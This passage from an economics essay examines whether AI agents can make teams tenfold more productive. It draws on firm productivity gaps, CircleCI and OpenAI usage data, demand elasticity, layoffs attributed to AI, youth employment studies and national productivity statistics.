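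Liability is a different kind of obstacle, because someone has to answer for mistakes. Physicians in the trial of two scribes reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors. As long as physicians are responsible for the notes, they have good reason to read them carefully, even if errors become rare. A hospital could decide to check only some notes, but it would need to know how often the scribe makes mistakes and who pays when one harms a patient. A company could similarly let an agent accept routine changes to contracts worth less than $10,000, where a bad clause would do limited damage. This change in approval rules would save its lawyers time even without a better model.

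Where the law requires a licensed professional to approve the work, an employer can't drop that step, however reliable the agent is. AI scribes have spread quickly in health care, but they leave the physician in charge of the note. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen overstated the limits on health care when he told the Federal Reserve conference, as Brown reports, that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change".

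## Are some teams and firms pulling far ahead of others?

Similar firms differed widely in productivity long before generative AI. In a 2011 review, *What Determines Productivity?*, Chad Syverson reported that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity got 1.9 times as much output from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, a 2009 paper by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, found ratios of about five to one or more in those countries.

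These ratios compare total factor productivity. Gaps in labour productivity are wider, partly because some factories have more machinery per worker. In an earlier study of American plants using 1977 data, Syverson found that labour productivity at the 90th percentile was more than four times that at the 10th, and that at the 95th it was more than seven times that at the 5th. If the 95th percentile was above the median by the same ratio as the 5th was below it, a plant at the 95th percentile was about 2.6 times as productive as the median plant.

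By this standard, a tenfold gap between a leading team and an average one would be extraordinary, but a tenfold gap between the best and the worst would be less surprising. If a firm starts out four times as productive as another, and the other doesn't improve, it needs only a 2.5-fold gain to be ten times as productive. That gain is the low end of what Levie's estimate of routine engineering work would allow.

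### Software teams

CircleCI automatically builds and tests software companies' programs each time a developer changes the code. The second-quarter edition of CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers more than 20 million of these runs in March 2026. On the main version of the code, which receives finished changes, the top 5% had nine times as many runs a day as the median. Other comparisons give very different gaps.

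| Runs a day on the main version | Leading group | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All team sizes, top 5% | 15.6 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Teams of 11 to 25 people, top 5% | 58.5 | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| Per contributor, top 5% | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Per contributor, 20 busiest organisations | 11.8 | 1.1 | 10.7 |

The ninefold figure mixes teams of very different sizes, and 200 engineers naturally change more code than five. Among teams of similar size, the gap is about fourfold. Per contributor it is 2.8-fold, close to the gap between a leading and a median American factory in 1977. The comparison is rough because test runs measure activity, not output.

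Only the 20 busiest of thousands of organisations reach a tenfold lead per person. About a third of their runs start on a schedule or from another program, while nearly all of the median team's runs start with a change to the code. If the same share of runs on the main version start that way, leaving them out would reduce the lead to about sevenfold. CircleCI describes the runs as successful updates, but one update can set off several runs, and nearly a quarter of runs on the main version fail.

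CircleCI also reports that the lead of the top 5% grew from eightfold to ninefold between its two 2026 editions. That increase is doubtful because the eightfold lead comes from figures of 13.4 and 1.7 runs a day, which in the annual edition are totals for all versions of the code, including unfinished work.

The annual edition has better evidence of a widening gap. CircleCI found that between September 2024 and September 2025, total runs rose 97% at the 95th percentile and 4% at the median. On the main version, runs rose 26% at the 95th percentile and fell 7% at the median. The gap therefore widened by about 89% in all activity but by only 35% in work that reached the main version. The top teams already had about four times as many runs as the median in 2024, before coding agents became common.

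In *More code, less delivery*, a blog post about the annual edition, Bowley objects that a run is neither a release nor a feature. Bowley also points out that one team ran about 130,000 a day, and that runs in the top group lasted six seconds on average. The busy team could inflate an average, such as the 59% rise in activity that CircleCI puts first among its findings, but it would hardly change a median or a 95th percentile. The six-second runs are more troubling, because a team could reach the top 5% by running many trivial checks.

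CircleCI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the checks, and its second-quarter report ends by recommending a CircleCI product that runs them earlier. It also doesn't report how much AI each team used, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from AI.

### Tokens and spending

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* measures how much the company's business customers use AI by counting output tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model generates. In June 2026, the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January.

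An increase that fast probably reflects a change in how people use AI. An agent working through a long task generates far more text than a chat assistant answering a question. If heavy users switch to agents first, the gap in token use widens even if they don't finish more work. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

Other measures of use give smaller gaps. At the leading firms, 21% of active users used plugins, which connect agents to a company's data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) found that employees at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median employee. An earlier OpenAI analysis, *Introducing B2B Signals*, put the gap between firms at 3.5-fold and found that the number of messages explained only 36% of it. The rest came from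 asking AI to do more with each message.

The gap in spending is far larger. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used payment records from customers of Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software. In October 2026, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, the top 10% spent $801, and the median firm spent $16.32. The top 1% spent 625 times as much as the median firm, but spending is an input, and productivity can't plausibly differ by nearly that much.

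For a firm in the top 1%, that is about $122,000 per employee a year. At the $300,000 salary assumed earlier for engineers, output per employee would have to rise by more than 41% to justify that spending. Kharazian describes the top spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Their investors may be willing to pay for AI long before it earns a return, so high spending isn't proof of high productivity.

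### What executives report

Surveys of executives come closer to measuring output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The survey defined labour productivity as sales volume per employee, according to NDTV's *Over 90% Of Companies Admit AI Has Done Nothing For Employment*.

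Sales per employee is a measure of output, but the executives gave their impressions of AI's effect on it, and they could overlook a gain in one team. If a team of ten became ten times as productive at a firm with 1,000 equally productive employees, total output would rise by at most 9%, and by less if other departments couldn't use all the extra work. An executive who saw sales rise by 3% might attribute the increase to a good year.

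*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, of nearly 750 corporate executives, which found that gains in labour productivity were positive but varied between sectors. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, on what appears to be the same survey, gives the average gain as 1.8% in 2025. A tenfold gain is a rise of 900%, so with an average of 1.8%, at most one firm in 500 could have made one, even if all the others gained nothing. This calculation takes the executives' answers at face value and applies to whole firms rather than single teams.

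Both surveys mostly describe the period before agents spread through offices. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* dates the four-country survey to between November 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI's token gap more than tripled after that. Still, many firms were making little use of AI by the middle of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all. In November, executives told Peck that most companies had given their workers AI tools but hadn't worked out what to do next (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026).

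### When AI makes workers more alike

In several experiments, AI reduced differences in performance between people. The support tool described earlier helped novices much more than experienced workers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, work quality rose 43% among consultants who had been below average and 17% among those who had been above it. If a weaker consultant used to score 4 and a stronger one 6, their new scores would be about 5.7 and 7, and the stronger consultant's lead would fall from 50% to 23%.

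Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar narrowing that year among professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks. A model can supply knowledge or phrasing that weaker workers lack and stronger ones already have. Stronger workers may also have less room to improve because they already score near the maximum.

AI can also widen differences when people have to judge its advice for themselves. In the experiment mentioned earlier, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, small-business owners in Kenya got advice from an AI business adviser. Those whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while those whose businesses had been struggling did worse. Agents leave people with more of these judgments to make, such as what to do and whether a result is wrong. So the early experiments with chat assistants may overstate how much agents will help weaker workers catch up.

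AI can widen the gap between employers even if it narrows the gap between their workers at one task. Suppose two insurers each have an experienced claims handler who prepares 10 decisions a day and a new one who prepares 5. With an AI assistant, the experienced handlers prepare 11 and the new ones 9, so the experienced handlers go from preparing twice as many decisions to about 1.2 times as many. Each insurer's handlers now prepare 20 decisions a day in total, up from 15. But at the first insurer, a manager still has to approve every decision and can approve only 16 a day, so output rises only to 16.

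The second insurer then lets agents settle simple claims, and its staff handle only the difficult ones. If it completes 48 claims a day with the same number of people, it is three times as productive as the first. The two insurers were equally productive at first and bought the same assistant, which had the same effect on their handlers. The gap comes from the approval step, which an experiment on preparing decisions would not measure.

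Experiments also give AI to both strong and weak workers, whereas firms choose whether to adopt it. Suppose AI would raise productivity by 15% at a strong firm and by 30% at a weak one. The gap between them would narrow if both adopted it, but widen by 15% if only the strong firm did.

### Strong firms adopt first

American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, were much bigger than those that didn't. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups' financial accounts for 2024. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had $210 million and 424.

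Companies with higher revenue per employee in earlier accounts were also more likely to adopt, even after Chatterji and colleagues allowed for the number of employees, the industry and the amount of equipment. Adopters had invested more per employee in research and in overheads such as sales and administration. Economists use spending on these overheads as a rough measure of investment in organisation. The researchers measured these investments as of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't have caused them.

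The link between productivity and heavy use is weaker. Adopters that generated the most tokens per employee tended to have higher revenue per employee, but this link largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Larger companies were more likely to adopt but used less AI per employee. The comparison is also limited because some companies without ChatGPT Enterprise may have used a rival's AI, and all the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. But Yotzov and colleagues, who don't work for an AI company, also found more use of AI at more productive firms.

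A simple comparison of heavy and light users probably overstates what AI did. In CircleCI's data, the top teams' lead in all activity grew from about fourfold to eightfold in a year. Even if AI caused the entire increase, it would have doubled a lead that already existed.

Following firms over time removes some of this bias. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, dated each firm's adoption by when it installed AI products, and found that adopters then increased their patenting relative to other firms. The effect was not concentrated among larger or high-tech firms, so a head start in size or technology doesn't easily explain it. But a firm might install AI because it is about to expand its research. Patents are also closer to an intermediate product than to output, since many never lead to anything a customer buys.

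The experiment with 515 startups assigned firms at random, which avoids both kinds of selection. It is therefore the best evidence here that learning to reorganise around AI can put a firm ahead of one that started out equal, though the rise in completed tasks was modest.

### Can the others catch up?

Neither CircleCI nor OpenAI shows whether the same teams or firms stay ahead. OpenAI picks a new top tenth every month, and CircleCI's 95th percentile can be a different team each time. A growing gap between the top and the middle could therefore come from a few that stay ahead, or from many firms that each spend a month at the top during a large project.

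Falling AI prices help latecomers. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the price of real projects falls as fast, the $165,000 of AI that Sumner's agents used to rewrite Bun would cost about $13,000 after one year. In Kharazian's payment data, the average price per token also fell, by 21% in a month.

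But most firms probably lag because they don't know how to use AI, not because of its price. The median firm in Kharazian's data spends so little on AI that halving the price would save it about $8 per employee a month, and it could afford much more.

That knowledge can spread quickly, as it did through the case studies in the startup experiment. Sumner published a detailed account of how the Bun rewrite worked, and an engineer who has run dozens of agents can take the method to a new employer. AI companies also have a reason to spread it, because they earn more if ordinary customers use AI as heavily as the leaders do. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) advises firms to turn individual employees' methods into shared ones, and offers to compare a customer's use with that of the top tenth.

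Some departments that started late are now adopting agents quickly. OpenAI reports that weekly users of Codex, its agent, grew 108-fold in its customers' legal departments between February and June 2026, compared with fivefold among engineers. The legal departments started with far fewer users, and these figures again measure use.

Other advantages are harder to copy. A rival with Sumner's model and method but without Bun's tests would have had no comparable way to check the result. An insurer with 20 years of well-recorded claims decisions has a similar advantage, because it can use those records to instruct and test agents.

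Firms also learn by reorganising, and competitors can't copy everything they learn. An insurer can describe its new approval rules to a competitor, but its staff know from experience which claims the AI agents get wrong. The competitor would have to make some of the same mistakes before it could safely stop reviewing simple claims. Meanwhile, the first insurer can use its extra profits to improve its data or cut prices.

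The most productive firms had been pulling ahead of others for years before generative AI. *The Best versus the Rest*, a 2016 OECD paper by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity in services grew by 3.6% a year among the leaders and 0.4% among the rest. In manufacturing, the rates were 2.8% and 0.6%. Over those 12 years, the gap widened by about 46% in services and 30% in manufacturing.

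At the pace seen in services, a fourfold gap would take about 29 years to become tenfold. AI would have to widen the gap far faster to make it tenfold within a few years. The OECD researchers chose a new group of leaders each year, so their figures don't show that the same firms stayed ahead. They suspected that new technology and methods were spreading more slowly from the leaders to other firms, and that digital markets increasingly rewarded the best firm at the expense of the rest.

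In a later OECD paper, *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants* (2020), Giuseppe Berlingieri and colleagues reported that firms further behind the leaders tended to grow faster. However, these firms caught up more slowly in industries that relied heavily on digital technology and skilled workers. Agents have spread furthest in those industries, so cheap AI may not be enough to close the gap there.

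Competition can also narrow the gap without slower firms catching up. Syverson found smaller productivity differences in industries where customers could easily switch between producers, because the least productive plants struggled to survive there. If an insurer that has redesigned its work around AI cuts its prices and a slower rival closes, the measured gap among the remaining insurers shrinks.

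## Would a team with ten times the output need fewer people?

A team that becomes ten times as productive could do its old work with a tenth of its people. Levie expects companies to keep the people and find more work for them. He explains why in *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, an essay from December 2025. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century English economist who noticed that as steam engines needed less coal for the same work, Britain burned more of it, because people found many more uses for the engines.

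Levie argues that AI agents will have the same effect on office work. He imagines a ten-person services firm that has never had its own software, because building and maintaining an app would have taken several people. If one employee can make a prototype in a few days, the firm starts a project it would never have considered. Levie expects demand for many kinds of work to rise 10- or 100-fold. He also expects people to remain necessary, because a job is more than the tasks an agent can do. In Every's account of his view, an agent can write a piece of code, but an engineer still has to decide whether the feature is worth releasing.

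Levie's historical example is marketing, which employed a few hundred thousand Americans in the 1970s and employs a few million now, although software has made the work far more efficient. He says these figures are a rough estimate from an AI model. Even if they are right, efficiency may not explain all of the growth, because total US employment roughly doubled over the same period and companies had other reasons to advertise more, such as rising consumer spending.

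Levie also points to Box, which had created 13 new job categories, such as AI architect and AI solutions manager, The News International reported in June. Box expected to grow from 2,900 employees at the start of 2026 to more than 3,000 by the start of 2027. Levie said that Box needed people to sell AI to its customers, and that higher productivity made it worth hiring for work that used to cost too much. In some markets, Box could now hire "one or two to do the work of 10". It also kept hiring software engineers, because they could now build more features.

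Box's experience shows that a company can use AI heavily and still hire. But growing from 2,900 to 3,000 employees is an increase of only 3.4%, and a new job category may contain a single person. Most companies buy AI rather than sell it, so they can't expect new jobs from AI sales. If Box wins customers from a rival, the rival may lose as many jobs as Box adds. Stephan Meier, a professor at Columbia Business School, doubts that hiring like Box's will make up for AI-related job losses elsewhere.

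### When cheaper work creates jobs

Whether a more productive team keeps its people depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price of its work falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the amount customers buy by about 0.5%.

Suppose that labour is a company's only cost, that the company passes all its savings on to customers, and that the price elasticity of demand, e, is the same at every price. If its workers become ten times as productive, the cost and price of each unit fall to a tenth. Customers then buy 10^e times as much. Since each worker produces ten times as much, the company needs 10^e / 10, or 10^(e − 1), times as many workers.

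| Elasticity (e) | Amount customers buy | Workers needed | A team of 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as many | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times as much | The same number | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as many | 316 |

So employment rises only if e is greater than 1. If the 10- to 100-fold rise in demand that Levie predicts came from a tenfold fall in price, e would be between 1 and 2. The team would stay the same size if e were 1 and grow tenfold if e were 2.

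The result changes a great deal if labour is not the only cost. If labour is half the cost of each unit, and the other half, such as offices, computers and AI, stays the same, tenfold productivity cuts the total cost by 45% instead of 90%. With e at 1.5, customers buy about 2.5 times as much, so the company needs only a quarter of its workers. To keep all of them, e would have to be about 3.9.

A company that keeps half the savings as profit gets the same result even if labour is its only cost, because the price again falls by 45%. If it keeps all the savings, customers have no reason to buy more, and a tenth of the workers can do the job. The company could use the profit to hire people for another project, but only if it has one worth doing.

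The assumption that e stays constant fails once customers have enough. If checking contracts became much cheaper, a company might have three times as many checked, but it would run out of contracts long before 32 times as many. In Apple's App Store, the monthly number of new apps at least doubled, but their total use did not rise.

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, believes that cheaper legal, consulting and financial services are already following the same pattern as coal. In April, Fortune (2026) objected that the paradox holds only when a lower price creates demand that did not exist before. Steam engines had that effect, but nobody knows yet whether cheaper legal advice will.

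A company can also grow while its industry loses jobs. Suppose ten companies with 100 employees each share a market equally, and one becomes ten times as productive. Its 100 people could now serve the whole market. If lower prices double demand, it needs 200 people, and its chief executive can truthfully say that AI led the company to hire. But if the other nine companies close, the industry has lost 800 of its 1,000 jobs. As the productivity gap between companies widens, hiring at the most productive ones becomes a worse guide to employment at the rest.

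### Layoffs attributed to AI

Other companies say AI lets them manage with fewer people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 announced cuts for November 2026. Employers attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

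Technology companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian made many of the earlier cuts. In November, consumer goods makers and insurers cited AI too. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said they were linking it to long-term plans for "how the work gets done", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. If it supplies the same amount of goods, each remaining worker will handle 25 to 43% more, far less than a tenfold increase.

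These 142,393 cuts also amount to less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million employees in the United States. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts of all kinds than in the first eleven months of 2025, and their hiring plans rose by 36%.

Employers may blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, since investors may prefer a layoff that sounds like progress to one that follows weak sales. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is among those who accuse companies of this "AI washing". Angelo cites a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of those that had tried AI or autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, and they made cuts whether or not the technology was producing returns. Some may have used AI as an excuse, while others may have believed in gains that never arrived, which is closer to what Levie calls "AI psychosis".

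One way to tell the difference is to ask employers what work AI will change, as Challenger's firm and the data company Lightcast recommend in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). If an insurer says AI agents will settle simple claims, outsiders can later check whether it needs fewer people per claim.

Layoff counts also miss jobs that disappear when employers don't replace people who leave. A team of 20 that loses two people a year and replaces neither will shrink to 16 in two years without a layoff. Hiring and employment records can show these losses.

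### What has happened to employment

In the Federal Reserve staff paper published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues call AI's effects on the labour market so far "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. They did most of their analysis in June. In November, US employers cut 6,000 jobs, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month of national figures isn't enough to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects hiring.

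Programming is a more useful case, because AI has produced some of its largest gains there. According to a Federal Reserve study described by The Decoder, the number of programming-heavy jobs was growing by just under 5% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the growth rate has nearly halved since then. Companies have kept adding programmers, which is evidence against mass replacement, but hiring has not surged as it would under a strong Jevons effect.

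Young workers have done worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group is therefore about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

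The 19% is a gap between the exposed group and the comparison group, not the share of jobs that AI destroyed. If a graduate becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, the exposed group shrinks and the comparison group grows, so the gap widens even though the graduate has a job. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the sample was only about 2% below its November 2022 level, although every older age group had grown.

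Critics offered other explanations for the gap, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Google economists blamed interest rates, while others blamed the pandemic, remote work or earlier overhiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work. Their answer on education is weaker, because the gap shrinks when they adjust for occupations' education levels. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They therefore present the gap as a pattern, not a measured effect of AI.

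Government records, which aren't limited to one payroll company's customers, show a similar pattern. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* compares industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately, before many companies could have reorganised around AI, so something else probably contributed.

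Two other studies suggest that the difficulty lies in getting hired. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares college graduates by subject. Those from the most exposed subjects were initially 5 percentage points less likely to be employed, and they earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

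Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such deterioration. They used a national household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with that in earlier summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly, even when the measure included those who said they wanted a job but were not officially counted as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work, which gives the critics some support.

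The findings can be reconciled. Earnings can fall while unemployment stays flat if graduates settle for badly paid jobs. A household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest change. Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the losses. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) concludes that AI has reduced demand for work it can do more efficiently than people, while a Brookings review calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

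The national effect has been small. Tyler Atkinson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculated that if the whole fall in employment among the young workers most exposed to AI had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022.

These studies can't show what a tenfold gain would do to a team. They measure how exposed occupations are to AI, not how productive teams are, and most teams have gained far less than tenfold. The experiment with 515 startups comes closer to showing the effect. The startups that studied how to reorganise completed more tasks, and their demand for labour did not change. But startups usually have more work than their staff can do, so an insurer's claims department might respond differently.

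### Pay and workload

If a company lowers its prices by the full amount it saves, its customers get the gain. Otherwise its owners and workers divide it, through profits, pay or shorter hours. Levie predicts that as agents take over more of a workflow, "we will simply expect more" from the work. Employees could then work the same hours but have to meet a higher target.

Suppose an analyst who used to write two reports a week can write six with agents. If the manager raises the target to six, the company gets the entire gain. If the manager raises it to four, the analyst has a third of the week free. But if the manager also expects four from an analyst on a team without agents, that analyst has to work twice as many hours.

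The studies disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had changed how many young workers they employ but not those workers' base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Edlich and Slok estimate that heavy use lowered growth in real wages by 6.7% after 2023, but they found no detectable effect on employment. The estimated decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant change.

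Edlich and Slok conclude that companies are keeping the gains by holding down pay. That weakens Slok's own comparison with coal, because customers have less reason to buy more if companies keep the gains instead of cutting prices. Their figures are averages for whole occupations, so they can't show whether people on faster teams earn more than people on slower ones.

Some workers have received part of the gain as time. AI scribes, for example, reduced the Providence clinicians' after-hours paperwork. Other workers may have more checking to do. Angelo cites a 2025 survey by the AI company Rev in which heavy users encountered three times as many AI errors and spent nearly ten times as long getting answers. These users may have been asking harder questions, so the survey doesn't prove that AI added to their workload.

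Experienced workers appear to be in a stronger position than beginners. In the ADP data, their numbers grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This fits the O-ring argument, in which the remaining human steps become more valuable as AI improves the rest. But experienced workers have to start as beginners, and a team that hires no beginners for several years may later lack reviewers who can tell when an agent is wrong.

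## Would tenfold gains in some teams show up in the wider economy?

One team's tenfold gain is far too small to show in national figures. Whether many such gains would show depends on how much of the economy's work those teams do and how much of their extra output others can use.

### From one team to the whole economy

Suppose 2% of an economy's costs come from certain tasks, such as writing software, and AI makes those tasks ten times as productive. The effect on total output depends on how easily people can substitute what those tasks produce for other things.

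In the first case, every product needs the tasks in a fixed proportion, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Of every $100 of costs, $2 goes to the tasks and $98 to everything else. After the tenfold gain, the tasks cost $0.20, so the same output costs $98.20. If the freed workers and equipment move to other work, the economy can produce 1.8% more than before (100/98.2 = 1.018).

In the second case, people keep spending 2% of their money on the tasks. The price has fallen to a tenth of what it was, so they get ten times as much. Economists usually represent this with a formula that multiplies the inputs together, each raised to the power of its share of spending. Output therefore rises by a factor of 10^0.02 = 1.047, or 4.7%.

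| Productivity of the tasks | Rise in total output with fixed proportions | Rise in total output with constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 times | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 times | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 100 times | 2.0% | 9.6% |

The first row matches the measured rise in software releases among developers with AI tools, and the second matches the gain per dollar in the Bun rewrite. With fixed proportions, raising the gain from tenfold to a hundredfold adds almost nothing, because these tasks never made up more than 2% of spending in the economy.

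All these figures are one-time rises in the level of output. If every team doing these tasks became ten times as productive within a year, growth that year would be 1.8 or 4.7 percentage points higher. Growth would then return to its old rate, but output would stay permanently higher. Spread over ten years, the same gain would add about 0.2 or 0.5 points a year, which economists could easily miss. To keep growth higher for longer, AI would have to keep improving the same tasks or spread to new ones.

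### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the economy is closer to the case of fixed proportions. The tasks they call "weak links" limit the economy's output as a bottleneck limits a team's.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity while the labour and machines used for everything else stayed the same:

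total output compared with before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the tasks' share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An elasticity of 0 means tasks are used in fixed proportions, and 1 means each task's share of spending stays constant.

| Elasticity of substitution | Infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Infinitely productive office and other cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
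|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% more output | 14% more |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 238% more |

The results for software are small partly because nobody in this calculation changes jobs. If programmers and their equipment could move freely to other work, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be about 4% instead of 2%. The 2% share used for software may also be too low, because it roughly matches the share of the software publishing industry, and many programmers work elsewhere. Programming-heavy jobs are concentrated in professional and technical services, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026).

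The result for cognitive work depends far more on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. At that value, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by less than 20%, while at 0.75 it would more than triple output. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes from different estimates of this number and of how many tasks AI will eventually take over.

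The main historical evidence for the weak-links argument comes from computers. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) raises the question of whether someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted that the US economy would keep growing at about 2% a year.

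Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the old ones. The US private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, in their main estimate. This suggests AI will do more for growth by spreading to new tasks than by getting better at coding. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic". The loss also falls to 57% with a lower elasticity.

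### The official productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the latest quarter, or about 0.9% over the three months. Quarterly figures are volatile, so the yearly figure is the better guide.

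Productivity has grown faster in recent years than it did before the pandemic. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco calculations that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, compared with 1.5% between 2005 and 2022. During the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, it grew by 3.3% a year.

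The timing suggests that something other than AI started the pickup. The think tank EIG dates it to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, when companies were still investing little in AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far and that the pickup mostly reflects older causes. The latest figures don't show a further acceleration as AI agents spread. Productivity grew 2.1% over the past year, slightly below the average since 2023.

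Investment and heavier use of existing resources explain roughly 0.6 points of the one-point increase in growth. According to International Business Times, they contributed 1.3 percentage points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder. It rose only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity rose about 2.5%.

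AI could still account for part of the contribution from investment. If a company buys servers to run AI agents and its staff get more done, the gain may be counted under investment in servers instead of total factor productivity. But the pickup began before most companies had bought any such servers, so they can't explain how it started.

Comparing industries gives slightly more evidence that AI has raised productivity. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity grew faster in industries with more AI adoption. But a few industries produced most of the national gain, and adoption explained little of the change since late 2022. Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but each group's trend was fairly steady over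 time. If AI were the cause, growth in the most exposed industries should have sped up relative to the others.

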